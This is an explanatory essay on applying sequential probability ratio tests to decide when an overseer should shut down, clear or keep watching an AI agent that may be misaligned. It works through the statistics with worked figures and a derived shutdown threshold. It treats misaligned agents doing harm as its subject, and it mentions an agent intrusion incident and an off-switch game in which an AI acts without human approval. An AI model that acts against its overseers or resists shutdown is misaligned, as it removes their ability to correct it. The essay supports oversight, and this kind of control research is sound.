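# Sequential probability ratio tests for deciding whether to shut down an AI agent

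## The decision to stop an agent, clear it or keep watching

A sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) is a statistical procedure for choosing between two hypotheses while evidence is coming in. After each observation, whoever runs the test uses a rule fixed in advance to decide whether to accept one of the hypotheses or take another observation.

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that uses software tools to carry out tasks without a person directing each step. It may write and run code, send messages or change files. A monitor, usually a second program, reads the record of each task and flags the ones that look suspicious. The overseer is the person, team or company with the authority to switch the agent off. After each task, the overseer can shut the agent down, clear it and stop monitoring, or let it do one more task and look again. If the agent is misaligned, that next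 task provides more evidence but also does damage.

Abraham Wald and others worked out the statistical theory of such decisions in the 1940s. Researchers have since applied separate pieces of it to AI agents, but a search of the literature up to October 2026 found no complete application to shutting down an agent that may be misaligned.

An overseer who can shut down an agent still has to decide when to do so. The security company CrowdStrike sells an "AI Kill Switch" that terminates an agent, blocks it from launching again and cuts off its network access. In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, Ariel Parnes of the security firm Mitiga objected that "a brake doesn't tell you when to press it". Theorists have mostly studied whether an agent would let anyone shut it down. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*,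 modelled an AI and a human who want the same outcome but see different things, and proved that the best joint policy sometimes has the AI act without waiting for the human's approval. Their game lasts a single step and has no penalty for getting the human's feedback. The overseer's problem has many steps, each of which may carry a penalty, but the switch is assumed to work.

### Hypotheses, odds and costs

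Under the misaligned hypothesis, H1, the agent pursues aims its overseer would reject, to a degree that causes harm. Under the aligned hypothesis, H0, it does not. The overseer starts with some probability p that H1 is true. Odds are more convenient here than probabilities. The prior odds are p/(1−p), so a probability of 1% corresponds to odds of 1/99.

The likelihood ratio, L, is the probability of the observations if the agent is misaligned divided by their probability if it is aligned. By Bayes' rule, the posterior odds, meaning the odds that the agent is misaligned given the evidence, equal the prior odds times L.

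As a running example with invented figures, suppose a monitor flags 1% of an aligned agent's tasks and 5% of a misaligned agent's, and that p, the prior probability of misalignment, is 1%. A flag is five times as probable under H1 as under H0, so one flag multiplies the odds of misalignment by 5, from 1/99 to 5/99, which is a probability of 5/104, or about 4.8%. Counting agents gives the same answer. Of 10,000 agents, 100 are misaligned and 9,900 are aligned. On a single task, the monitor flags about 5 of the misaligned agents and 99 of the aligned ones, so about 5 of the 104 flagged agents are misaligned. A second flag would raise the odds to 25/99 and the probability to about 20%.

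Each task without a flag multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, so it takes roughly 39 of them to cancel one flag. Multiplying the ratios assumes that, for an agent of a given kind, the results of different tasks are independent, which may well be false for real agents. The two flag rates also have to differ. If the monitor flagged both kinds of agent equally often, L would stay at 1 however long the watch lasted. *E-valuator* (2025), which tests whether an agent's current run is heading for a wrong answer, likewise notes that no test on its scores beats random guessing when successful and failed runs produce identical scores.

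The probability of shutting down an agent if it is aligned is α, and the probability of clearing an agent if it is misaligned is β. The chance that a particular shutdown was a mistake also depends on how common misalignment is. If 1% of agents are misaligned, as in the example, then a test with α = 5% and β = 10% that always reaches a verdict would stop 90 of the 100 misaligned agents in a group of 10,000. It would also stop 495 of the 9,900 aligned ones, so about 85% of the shutdowns would be mistakes. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

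There are four losses to set. The harm rate, h, is the expected harm per task from a misaligned agent, minus the value of any useful work it does. The false-shutdown loss, F, is the loss from shutting down an aligned agent, including the useful work it would have done. The false-clearance loss, M, is the loss from no longer watching a misaligned agent and letting it run. The watching loss, w, is the loss per task from testing or restricting an aligned agent, for instance in reviewers' time or withheld permissions.

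| Overseer's choice | Loss if the agent is aligned (H0) | Loss if the agent is misaligned (H1) |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down | F | 0 |
| Clear | 0 | M |
| Watch one more task | w | h |

In the running example, h = 1 and F = 1,000, so shutting down an aligned agent is as bad as letting a misaligned one carry out a thousand tasks. h is an average over harms that range from a corrupted file to an intrusion like the one OpenAI's agents carried out at Hugging Face in July 2026.

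An overseer has to weigh the expected loss from shutting down against the harm from all the tasks the agent would still do, along with the chance that further evidence changes the decision. After one flag, shutting down carries an expected loss of about 952 (the 95.2% chance that the agent is aligned, times F), while one more task carries an expected harm of 0.048. The expected harm from a single task is nearly always small beside F, so an overseer who compared only those two numbers would keep watching a harmful agent for a very long time.

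### Why a test of fixed length suits the problem badly

The ordinary way to test a hypothesis is to choose a number of observations, collect them all and then decide. QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, a lecture on the origins of the SPRT, describes an objection to this method that arose when the US Navy wanted to compare two projectile designs during the Second World War. The standard advice was to fix a number of paired firings, say 1,000, and call a design superior if it won more than 53% of them. Captain Garret Schuyler complained that this was wasteful because a seasoned ordnance officer would often see long before the end that one design was better or worse. Milton Friedman and Allen Wallis could not fully solve the problem and passed it to Wald, who proposed letting the results determine the number of firings.

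Schuyler worried that a fixed-length test would waste shells, but a fixed-length test of a misaligned agent can allow harm. Suppose the overseer commits to a test of 200 tasks and the monitor raises 8 flags in the first 100. A misaligned agent would raise at least that many about one time in eight. The odds of misalignment are then about 89 to 1, or 98.9%. Stopping at once carries an expected loss of about 11 units, which is the 1.1% chance that the agent is aligned times F, the loss from stopping an aligned agent. Finishing the test carries an expected harm of about 99 units. The remaining 100 tasks could hardly clear the agent, because even if none of them raised a flag, misalignment would still be more likely than not.

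The false-alarm rate of a fixed-sample test holds only if the overseer checks the results once, at the end. If the overseer checks repeatedly and stops the test when the results look bad, the false-alarm rate rises. A sequential test's error rates account for repeated checks.

Sequential testing also saves observations when the agent is fine, which matters where trials cost money. *AgentAssay* (2026) applies the SPRT to regression testing, which checks whether a changed agent still passes its tests as often as it used to. With α = 5% and β = 10%, it estimates that a fixed test needs about 109 trials to tell a 90% pass rate from an 80% one, while the sequential test needs an average of about 52 if the agent is fine and 34 if it has got worse. The figure of 34 looks too low, because Wald's approximations give about 54 trials in both cases with the same inputs, so a saving of about half is the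 safer estimate.

### What one more observation costs

Sequential analysis developed around inspection problems, in which an observation costs the same whichever hypothesis is true. A factory that tests lamps by burning them out loses one lamp per test, whether the batch is good or bad. Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, gave explicit solutions for the case of two possible actions and a sampling cost proportional to the number of observations. QuantEcon's *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald’s Problem* has the same structure, with a loss for each kind of error and a constant cost for each further draw. In its worked example, either error costs 25 and a draw costs 1.25, and the best rule is to keep sampling while the probability of the second hypothesis is between 0.256 and 0.794. Doubling the cost of a draw makes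 the decision-maker stop sooner and err more often. *On Cost-Aware Designs for Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2025) notes that when every observation costs the same, minimising the expected total cost amounts to minimising the expected number of observations.

For a possibly misaligned agent this no longer holds. The next task causes a loss of h if the agent is misaligned and w if it is aligned, so the expected loss is the current probability of misalignment times h, plus the current probability of alignment times w. If w is zero for now and h = 1 as before, the expected loss from the next task is 0.01 before any evidence has come in, 0.048 after one flag, 0.20 after two, and 0.99 at the halfway point of the 200-task test above, about a hundred times its starting value. The number of tasks watched is also a poor measure of the total loss, because a thousand tasks cause no loss if the agent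 is aligned but as much as a false shutdown if it is misaligned.

Medicine has long faced the problem that collecting more evidence can harm people. *Interim analyses and stopping rules in cancer clinical trials* considers a trial in which more patients are dying on the experimental treatment and nobody had predicted a delayed benefit. It argues that continuing in case "something might turn up" is foolhardy or even callous, because the same principle could justify continuing indefinitely at the patients' expense. *A simulated sequential analysis based on data from two MRC trials* (Donaldson, Whitehead and colleagues, 1993) reanalysed two completed lung-cancer trials as if interim analyses had been planned. Both would have reached a conclusion after substantially fewer patients and fewer deaths. Monitoring drugs already on sale is even more like monitoring a deployed agent, since people keep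 using the product while evidence accumulates. Safety researchers commonly monitor these drugs for adverse events with the maximized SPRT, a variant of Wald's test, as *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* describes.

In a few existing mathematical models, the cost of an observation depends on which hypothesis is true. *Learning to be safe, in finite time* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020) considers a set of machines, some of them unsafe, and scores a testing policy by its "handicap", the number of times it uses an unsafe machine. Testing a safe machine adds nothing to the handicap, just as watching an aligned agent has no cost when w = 0. If safe machines never failed, a single failure would prove a machine unsafe, and one that failed 5% of the time would last 20 uses on average. When safe machines can also fail occasionally, a single failure is no longer proof, so the paper uses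 a one-sided SPRT. This test discards a machine when L reaches 1/α and otherwise keeps watching, without ever clearing one. It discards every unsafe machine after a finite expected number of trials, and keeps a machine that is safe by a clear margin with probability at least 1−α. A smaller α protects more of the safe machines but leaves the unsafe ones running longer. The model doesn't include F. The designer picks the share of safe machines to keep, and nothing in the model weighs the loss of the others against the harm avoided.

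Cohen, Zhao and Swami (2014), in *Optimal Index Policies for Anomaly Localization in Resource-Constrained Cyber Systems*, assign each faulty component of a computer system a cost per unit of time until someone finds and fixes it, with higher costs for critical components. *Universal Scheme for Optimal Search and Stop* (2014) is more general and lets the cost of an experiment depend on both the experiment and the true hypothesis. It requires every cost to be positive, which excludes the limiting case of an aligned agent that costs nothing to watch.

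### One run, one deployment or every copy

"Shutting down the agent" can mean at least three things. The overseer may end a single run, such as one attempt to fix a bug. They may end a deployment, so that the agent stops working for a given organisation or purpose. Or they may withdraw every copy of the underlying model.

Ending a run loses the least. If the agent was aligned, F is the lost work plus the effort of starting again or handing the job to a person. Most of the published sequential methods for agents work at this level. *E-valuator* checks the run after each step and counts it as successful if it finishes without an alarm. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) constructs an alarm that has at most a preset probability of ever going off if the risk stays acceptable. When it goes off, the operator can stop the agent, pass the case to a human or make the agent look up its information again. Both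 methods test whether an answer is likely to be wrong or too risky. This is only indirect evidence for H1, because an aligned agent can fail through incompetence and a misaligned agent can produce a long series of correct answers.

A kill switch like CrowdStrike's acts on a deployment, at least where it succeeds in blocking a relaunch. F then includes all the work the agent would have done there, minus whatever a replacement can do. If every copy is withdrawn, F includes the losses of all the model's users, most of whom have seen nothing go wrong.

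The same evidence can therefore justify one kind of shutdown and not another. Suppose two flags have brought the probability of misalignment to 20%, and F is 5 for a run, 1,000 for a deployment and 1,000,000 for the whole model (invented figures again). The expected loss from a mistaken shutdown is then about 4 for the run, 800 for the deployment and 800,000 for the model. The harm from leaving a misaligned model running also grows, since many copies do harm at the same time, but not necessarily in proportion to F. An overseer might reasonably end the run at once, keep the deployment running under closer watch, and treat the two flags as a small part of a much larger body of evidence about the model.

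## How Wald's test adds up evidence

An overseer using the SPRT keeps a running total of the evidence and compares it with an upper and a lower boundary after every task. The overseer shuts the agent down if the total reaches the upper boundary, clears the agent if it reaches the lower one, and otherwise has the agent do another task. Wald published the procedure in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

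The total is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio L, measured in nats. Each task multiplies L by some factor, so it adds the logarithm of that factor to the total. One nat of evidence multiplies the odds of misalignment by about 2.72, and a negative amount lowers them.

In the running example, a flag adds ln(0.05/0.01) = 1.609 nats, and a task without a flag adds ln(0.95/0.99) = −0.041 nats. If the overseer sets α, the rate of false shutdowns, at 1% and β, the rate of false clearances, at 5%, Wald's formulas give an upper boundary of 4.55 and a lower boundary of −2.99.

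The total starts at zero. Suppose the first flag comes on task 20. The nineteen clean tasks before it have lowered the total to −0.78, and the flag raises it to 0.83. Clean tasks continue to lower the total slightly, but flags on tasks 35 and 41 bring it to 3.26. If the next flag comes on task 48, the total reaches 4.62 and the overseer shuts the agent down.

Three flags add 4.83 nats, which is enough to cross the upper boundary if the third flag arrives by task 9. Four flags are enough if the fourth arrives by task 49, and five if the fifth arrives by task 89. The test clears the agent if the first 73 tasks are all clean, and each flag delays clearance by another 40 tasks. Without logarithms, the rule is that after n tasks, the test shuts the agent down if the number of flags is at least 2.76 + n/40 and clears it if the number is at most n/40 − 1.81.

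### Where the boundaries come from

Lehmann (2012), in *Sequential Probability Ratio Tests*, sets out in full the short argument behind Wald's boundaries. The test shuts the agent down when the likelihood ratio reaches an upper boundary, A. Every record of flags and clean tasks that ends in a shutdown therefore has a likelihood ratio of at least A, which means it is at least A times as probable if the agent is misaligned (H1) as if it is aligned (H0). The probabilities of all such records sum to 1−β under H1, which is the chance of stopping a misaligned agent, and to α under H0. Hence 1−β is at least A times α, and A can be at most (1−β)/α.

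The same reasoning applies to the lower boundary, B. Every record that ends in clearance has a likelihood ratio of at most B. The probabilities of these records sum to β under H1 and to 1−α under H0, so β is at most B times (1−α), and B is at least β/(1−α).

These are inequalities, and Wald turned them into a recipe by treating them as equalities. On the logarithmic scale:

- upper boundary: ln((1−β)/α), here ln(0.95/0.01) = 4.55
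- lower boundary: ln(β/(1−α)), here ln(0.05/0.99) = −2.99

The argument assumes that the test always ends eventually. *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, proves that it does when the observations are independent and the two hypotheses differ, and that the chance of being undecided after n observations shrinks at least geometrically as n grows.

To run the test, the overseer doesn't need to know how the total will behave on the way to a boundary. The two error rates are enough to set the boundaries, and the overseer uses the monitor's flag rates only to convert a task into nats.

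### How long the watch lasts

The average length of the test depends on how fast evidence accumulates. If the agent is misaligned, each task adds an average of 0.05 × 1.609 − 0.95 × 0.0412 = 0.0413 nats (D1). If the agent is aligned, each task subtracts an average of 0.0247 nats (D0). These information rates are Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how easily data from one probability distribution can be told apart from data from another.

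Wald's identity connects these rates with the length of the test. It applies to a sum of independent, identically distributed terms when the number of terms, N, depends on how the sum develops. If the decision to stop uses only what has already happened, and the expected value of N is finite, the expected final sum equals the expected N times the mean of one term. This holds because the overseer decides whether to allow each task before seeing its result, so each allowed task adds the same amount to the total on average, whatever came before it.

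The expected final total is easy to estimate. A misaligned agent ends at about 4.55 with probability 95% and at about −2.99 with probability 5%, which averages 4.18 nats. At 0.0413 nats per task, this takes about 101 tasks. An aligned agent ends at about −2.99 with probability 99% and at 4.55 with probability 1%, an average of −2.91, and at 0.0247 nats per task this takes about 118 tasks. In general:

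- if misaligned: expected N ≈ [(1−β) ln((1−β)/α) + β ln(β/(1−α))] / D1
- if aligned: expected N ≈ [(1−α) ln((1−α)/β) + α ln(α/(1−β))] / D0

With a harm rate of h = 1, a misaligned agent would do about 101 units of harm before the test reaches a decision. The expected number of tasks before a decision is inversely proportional to D1, so a better monitor that doubles D1 halves it. Stricter error rates increase it only slowly. Dividing α by ten raises the upper boundary by ln 10, or 2.3 nats, which adds about 53 tasks to the expected number for a misaligned agent.

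### Overshoot

The figures of 101 and 118 are approximate because Wald's formulas leave out overshoot. The total rarely lands exactly on a boundary, and overshoot is the amount by which it goes past.

Overshoot vanishes in special cases. *The sequential probability ratio test* gives one in which every observation either multiplies or divides the likelihood ratio by the same number t. If the boundaries are whole powers of t, the ratio always hits them exactly and Wald's equations hold without error. In the running example, the steps are very unequal. A clean task lowers the total by 0.041 nats, so it can pass the lower boundary by at most that amount. A flag raises the total by 1.609 nats, so it can pass the upper boundary by much more. Three flags in the first three tasks give a likelihood ratio of 125, when 95 would have been enough.

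The overseer who stops at 125 has stronger evidence than the test required, so the true rate of false shutdowns is lower than the target. Following every possible count of flags to its verdict gives the exact figures for the running example. The test shuts down 0.58% of aligned agents, against a target of 1%, and clears 4.9% of misaligned ones, against a target of 5%. The extra caution makes the test take longer. A misaligned agent carries out 116 tasks on average before the verdict, about 15% more than Wald's formula predicts, and an aligned one carries out 120.

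Lehmann argues that the effect will usually be moderate, because the excess comes from a single observation and cannot build up. He supports this with a test that distinguishes a success rate of 5% from one of 17%, with target error rates of 5% and 10%. Wald's boundaries give true error rates of 3.1% and 9.9%. The formulas predict averages of 30 and 25 observations, while the exact averages are 31.4 and 30.0. Adjusting the boundaries by trial and error lowers the exact averages to 30.5 and 26.1.

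In *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, Fischer and Ramdas (2024) point out that Wald's approximate boundaries guarantee neither of the target error rates, although software packages use them routinely. The boundaries do guarantee that the two true error rates add up to no more than α + β, that the false shutdown rate stays below α/(1−β), and that the false clearance rate stays below β/(1−α). In the running example those last two limits are 1.05% and 5.05%, so each rate can exceed its target by only about 0.05 percentage points.

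An overseer who needs a firm guarantee can use 1/α and β as the boundaries for the likelihood ratio. This barely changes the test here. The third flag must arrive by task 8 instead of task 9, the later deadlines also move up by one task, and 73 clean tasks still clear the agent. Fischer and Ramdas also propose a way to recover the evidence that overshoot wastes. Before each observation, they calculate how far the total could jump past the upper boundary, then increase the observation's weight as much as the false-alarm guarantee allows. In simulations of one-sided tests on normally distributed data, with α = 5%, this reduced the number of observations needed by between 3.4% and 11.8%. The reduction was largest when single observations carried the most evidence, which is also when overshoot is worst.

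### Why no other test is faster

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that no test whose two error rates are both at or below the SPRT's needs fewer observations on average, whether H0 or H1 is true. The other test may have a fixed length, stop by a different rule, or use random numbers. The result holds when the SPRT's lower boundary is below 1, its upper boundary is above 1, and the observations are independent and all come from the same distribution, which is one of two that the tester has specified completely.

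The theorem shows that no test with the same error rates as Wald's can reach a verdict on misaligned agents sooner on average, even if it takes longer over aligned ones. *The sequential probability ratio test* describes this result as unexpectedly strong.

Each task the agent runs before the shutdown decision has an expected loss of h if the agent is misaligned and w if it is aligned. For given error rates, the SPRT minimizes the expected number of tasks in both cases. It therefore also minimizes the total expected loss from those tasks, whatever h and w are, provided that the expected loss does not change from task to task.

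The proof introduces costs and a prior probability, which do not appear in the theorem, and then gets rid of them again. Lehmann and *Proof of optimality of the SPRT* (2003), a companion to the MIT notes, both follow this route:

1. Suppose that each kind of error has a loss attached, that every observation costs the same amount c, and that the tester starts with a prior probability for H0. Deciding at once has an expected loss that rises or falls in a straight line as this probability changes. The lowest expected loss from taking at least one more observation is a concave curve, and it is never below c. Near certainty it is therefore best to decide at once. If another observation is ever worth taking, it is worth taking only while the probability lies in a single interval between two cut-offs.

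2. After any number of observations the tester faces the same problem again. The supply of future observations is unlimited, and the money already spent is gone whatever happens next. Only the probability has changed, so the same two cut-offs apply. Keeping the probability between two fixed cut-offs amounts to keeping the likelihood ratio between two fixed boundaries, and that is an SPRT.

3. The argument also runs backwards. For any SPRT there are costs that make it the best rule, and one can choose them so that the prior probability of H0 is as close to 0 or to 1 as one likes.

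4. Now bring in a rival test with error rates no higher than those of the SPRT. Its total expected loss can't be lower, so any disadvantage must lie in the number of observations. When the prior is almost entirely on H1, only the number of observations under H1 counts, and the rival must need at least as many. Moving the prior to the other extreme gives the same result for H0.

The original paper had a gap in the second step. In *Notes on the Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, Skibinsky (1963) observed that the rule must be proved certain to end before it can be called the best, and that deriving this from the properties of an SPRT would make the paper's argument circular. His notes avoid this problem and also drop the original condition that the rival test have a finite expected length.

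The theorem guarantees only that the SPRT in the running example is the fastest test among those with error rates of at most 0.58% and 4.9%, the rates it actually has. A faster test may exist among those allowed the full 1% and 5%. The theorem also assumes independent observations, but the results of an agent's successive tasks may well be dependent.

### How much a sequential test saves

For the running example, the shortest fixed-length test that meets the 1% and 5% targets uses 234 tasks and shuts the agent down if the monitor raises seven or more flags. The SPRT needs about half as many tasks on average.

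| | Wald's formulas | SPRT, exact | Fixed-length test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned agents shut down | 1% | 0.58% | 0.98% |
| Misaligned agents cleared | 5% | 4.9% | 4.99% |
| Average tasks if aligned | 118 | 120 | 234 |
| Average tasks if misaligned | 101 | 116 | 234 |

A general answer to how much a sequential test saves came only recently. Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026), in *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*, studied Brownian motion, a continuous random path, that drifts either up or down at a known constant speed. The tester watches the path and must decide which way it is drifting. Because the path is continuous, it meets each boundary exactly, with no overshoot. Many tests on independent observations come close to this model when each observation carries little evidence.

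When the tester sets the same limit on both error rates, the SPRT reduces the average observation time by between 36% and 75%. The saving grows as the limit gets stricter, from 41% for error rates of 20% to 51% for 5% and 58% for 1%. Savings near 75% are impractical, since even a 70% saving requires an error rate of about 2 in 10 million.

The lower limit of 36% no longer holds when the error rates are unequal. Doerks and colleagues measure the saving under whichever hypothesis takes longer to test, and by that measure it can shrink almost to nothing. Suppose an overseer keeps α at 1% and pushes β towards zero to avoid clearing misaligned agents. By the paper's formulas, the average time spent watching an aligned agent approaches 99% of the length of the fixed-length test. The average for a misaligned agent levels off while the fixed-length test keeps growing, so nearly all of the saving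 is in time spent watching misaligned agents, which are the ones that do harm. An overseer who cares mainly about harm should therefore look at the two averages separately.

For α = 1% and β = 5%, the Brownian formulas give a saving of 47% if the agent is misaligned and 63% if it is aligned. The exact figures for the running example are 51% and 49%. A continuous path poorly approximates flags that are rare and carry a lot of evidence, so the Brownian results are only a rough guide for such a monitor.

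These savings are averages. When the 234-task test would have ended, the SPRT would still be running for about 9% of misaligned agents and 5% of aligned ones. The SPRT also takes longer if neither hypothesis is right. If an agent's true flag rate is about 2.5%, the evidence favors neither hypothesis on average, and the expected length is more than 200 tasks. Lehmann gives a case in which the SPRT needs more observations on average than a fixed test. To distinguish a success rate of 40% from one of 60% with error rates of 0.5%, a fixed test needs 160 observations, but the SPRT needs an average of 170 if the true rate is 50%.

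### Choosing the error rates

Wald (1945), in *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action*, let the investigator decide which risks of a wrong decision to accept. The 1948 theorem doesn't help with this choice, because it compares only tests whose error rates are already set.

At the upper boundary of the running example, the likelihood ratio is 95. If 1% of agents are misaligned, the odds of misalignment at that point are 95 to 99, so an agent that just reaches the boundary is still slightly more likely to be aligned than misaligned. If 10% are misaligned, the same ratio gives a probability of misalignment of about 91%. Cutting α to 0.1% would make mistaken shutdowns much rarer, but would let a misaligned agent carry out about 53 more tasks on average. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the prior probability p, the harm rate h and the loss F from a false shutdown.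 Wald's boundaries include none of these, so an overseer who wants to account for them has to derive the boundaries by weighing the harm from misaligned agents against the loss from false shutdowns.

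## The shutdown threshold when only a misaligned agent does harm

Watching an aligned agent can cause almost no loss, because the agent does its usual work while the monitor runs in the background. If the watching loss w is zero, the overseer gains nothing by clearing the agent and switching the monitor off. Wald's test then has no lower boundary, and the overseer only has to decide how much evidence is enough for a shutdown.

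*Asymptotically optimal multistage tests of simple hypotheses* (Bartroff, 2007) describes the same situation with a new drug. Doctors who prescribe it report its side effects. If these are unacceptably common, each further observation is costly and someone has to withdraw the drug. If they are insignificant, observation costs nothing and can continue forever. Bartroff calls the example idealized. He scores a test by the expected cost of sampling when the drug is harmful plus the probability of ever withdrawing it when it is harmless.

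With the overseer's prior and losses put in, that score becomes

expected loss = (1−p) × F × q + p × h × E1[N]

Here q is the probability that the overseer ever shuts down an aligned agent, N is the number of tasks before the shutdown, and E1 denotes an average over misaligned agents. The harm rate h is assumed to be the same for every task.

### Deriving the threshold

No published work on AI agents appears to contain the threshold derived here, but each step uses a standard result.

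1. By Wald's identity, E1[N] = E1[ln L]/D1, where L is the likelihood ratio at the shutdown.

2. An aligned agent is 1/L times as likely as a misaligned one to produce any given record that ends in a shutdown. Adding up all such records, as for Wald's boundaries, gives q = E1[1/L]. This requires the overseer to shut down every misaligned agent eventually, which any sensible rule must do here, because a misaligned agent that ran forever would do unlimited harm.

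3. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms (a case of Jensen's inequality). Applied to 1/L, this means that ln q is at least −E1[ln L]. A rule with false-shutdown probability q therefore lets a misaligned agent carry out at least ln(1/q)/D1 tasks on average.

4. The expected loss is then at least (1−p)Fq + (ph/D1) ln(1/q). Lowering q reduces the first term and increases the second, and their sum is smallest at q = ph/((1−p)FD1).

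The overseer can reach this minimum if L has the same value at every shutdown, because the inequality in step 3 then becomes an equality. When evidence arrives continuously, it is enough to stop the agent at the moment L reaches 1/q. Multiplying this value of L by the prior odds, p/(1−p), gives the rule: shut the agent down when the posterior odds of misalignment reach

F × D1 / h

If the prior odds are that high, the overseer should shut the agent down before its first task. In the running example, the threshold is 1,000 × 0.0413 / 1, or odds of about 41 to 1, a probability of 97.6%.

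The result can also be shown without Jensen's inequality. In *From sequential analysis to optimal stopping*, Lerche writes the expected loss of a sequential test as the average of a convex function of the final position of the evidence, then stops where that function is lowest. His problem is symmetric: Brownian motion drifts up or down at a known speed, and the loss from observation is the same either way. For the overseer, the corresponding function of the final total x is (1−p)F × e^(−x) + (ph/D1) × x. The first term is the loss from false shutdowns, which shrinks exponentially as the overseer demands more evidence. The second is the harm done while the overseer waits, which grows linearly.

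### What raises and lowers the threshold

The quantity h/D1 is the harm a misaligned agent does, on average, while the overseer gains one nat of evidence. In the running example, gaining one nat takes about 24 tasks, during which a misaligned agent does about 24 units of harm. At the threshold, the probability of misalignment times this harm equals the probability of alignment times F, and both products are about 23.6.

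If the overseer raises the required likelihood ratio by 1%, a misaligned agent carries out about a quarter of a task more on average, and the overseer spares about 1% of the aligned agents it would otherwise have shut down. The benefit of sparing those agents outweighs the extra harm until the ratio reaches the threshold, beyond which the extra harm is larger.

An overseer who weighed only the harm of the next task against F would wait until the odds reached F/h, or 1,000 to 1. A misaligned agent would complete an average of 279 tasks before then, compared with 201 under the best rule, and the overseer's total expected loss would be 24% higher. The factor D1 corrects this by counting the harm from all the tasks needed to learn something useful.

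A more informative monitor raises the threshold, because a misaligned agent does less harm while the overseer waits for more evidence. If D1 doubles, the overseer should wait for odds of 83 instead of 41. A misaligned agent still does less harm, since it reaches the higher threshold sooner, after about 109 tasks, and the overseer shuts down half as many aligned agents. With a poor monitor, the overseer should shut agents down on weaker evidence and accept more mistaken shutdowns.

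The threshold does not depend on the prior probability p, which affects only how much evidence is needed to reach it. If two overseers agree about F, h and the monitor, one who thinks that 10% of agents are misaligned should shut down at the same posterior odds as one who thinks that 1% are. The first starts at odds of 1 to 9 and needs 5.9 nats of evidence to reach the threshold of 41 to 1, while the second starts at 1 to 99 and needs 8.3.

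The rule also assumes that the agent would keep working indefinitely if it weren't shut down. An agent with only T tasks left can do at most hT more harm, so shutting it down is worthwhile only once the odds reach F/(hT). In the running example, the threshold with ten tasks left is 100 to 1. The correction starts to matter when fewer than about 24 tasks remain, which is the number it takes to gain one nat of evidence. The correction is weaker if F shrinks as the agent's useful work runs out.

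Under the same assumption, the threshold approaches zero as D1 does, so an overseer with a useless monitor should immediately shut down even an agent that is very probably aligned. That is right if the agent will run forever, because nothing would ever reveal the harm. For an agent with a limited number of tasks, the overseer should compare the harm from letting it finish, phT, with the loss from stopping it now, (1−p)F. At a 1% prior, stopping it now is better only if it has more than 99,000 tasks left.

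### The rule in the running example

To move from odds of 1 to 99 to odds of 41 to 1, the overseer needs a likelihood ratio of about 4,090, or 8.3 nats. The overseer therefore shuts the agent down as soon as it has raised at least 5.04 + n/40 flags after n tasks. Six flags are enough if the sixth comes by task 38, seven if the seventh comes by task 78, and eight if the eighth comes by task 118. The agent that raised eight flags in the first 100 tasks of a 200-task test had passed the threshold by then, with odds of 89 to 1.

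If 100 of 10,000 agents are misaligned, those 100 would do about 20,100 units of harm before the overseer shut them all down. The overseer would also shut down two or three of the 9,900 aligned agents, losing about 2,400 units. Shutting down all 10,000 agents at the start would lose 9.9 million units.

The table shows how the results change with each input. The monitor is the same throughout, and the figures treat the evidence as continuous.

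| h | F | p | Odds at shutdown | Probability at shutdown | Average tasks if misaligned | Harm if misaligned | Aligned agents shut down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1% | 41 | 97.6% | 201 | 201 | 0.024% |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 1% | 413 | 99.8% | 257 | 26 | 0.002% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1% | 4.1 | 80.5% | 146 | 1,456 | 0.24% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1% | 0.41 | 29.2% | 90 | 8,986 | 2.4% |
| 1 | 100 | 1% | 4.1 | 80.5% | 146 | 146 | 0.24% |
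| 1 | 10,000 | 1% | 413 | 99.8% | 257 | 257 | 0.002% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 41 | 97.6% | 257 | 257 | 0.002% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 10% | 41 | 97.6% | 143 | 143 | 0.27% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 50% | 41 | 97.6% | 90 | 90 | 2.4% |

When a misaligned agent does 100 units of harm per task, the overseer should shut the agent down once the probability that it is misaligned reaches 29%, even though it is still probably aligned. The threshold is this low because a misaligned agent would do about 2,400 units of harm, more than twice F, before the overseer gained another nat of evidence.

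Raising h a thousandfold, from 0.1 to 100, divides the threshold odds by a thousand but only cuts the average watch from 257 tasks to 90. When harm rates are high, an overseer gains more from a better monitor than from a lower threshold, since doubling D1 nearly halves the wait.

The figures in the table leave out overshoot, which averages about 0.6 nats in the running example. With overshoot included, a cut-off of 41 to 1 lets a misaligned agent carry out about 216 tasks on average instead of 201, and the overseer shuts down 0.014% of aligned agents instead of 0.024%. The best rule is still a single cut-off on the posterior odds, for the same reason as in the proof that Wald's test is optimal, but allowing for overshoot lowers the best cut-off in this example to about 24 to 1 (96%). This brings the average back to 203 tasks and the share of aligned agents shut down to 0.025%. An overseer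 who still uses 41 to 1 has an expected loss only about 1% above the minimum, so the simple formula is good enough for this monitor.

### The costs that conventional error rates imply

An overseer who sets error rates by convention implicitly sets a value for F, the loss from a false shutdown. With α = 1%, β = 5% and a 1% prior, Wald's test stops the agent when the odds of misalignment reach 95 to 99, a probability of only about 49%. This would be the best threshold if F × D1/h were 0.96, meaning that F equaled the harm from 23 tasks by a misaligned agent. In the running example, F equals the harm from 1,000 such tasks.

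Suppose the overseer watches the same 10,000 agents, never clears any of them, and shuts each one down if its likelihood ratio reaches 95. Ignoring overshoot, the misaligned agents do about 11,000 units of harm, slightly more than half what they do under the best rule. But the overseer also shuts down about 104 aligned agents, which adds a loss of 104,000 and brings the total to five times the minimum.

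The implied value of F also depends on the prior. If 10% of agents are misaligned, the same boundary implies that F equals about 256 tasks of harm, and if half of them are, about 2,300. So the same 1% error rate can be far too lax for one group of agents and too strict for another, even when each kind of mistake is as bad in one group as in the other.

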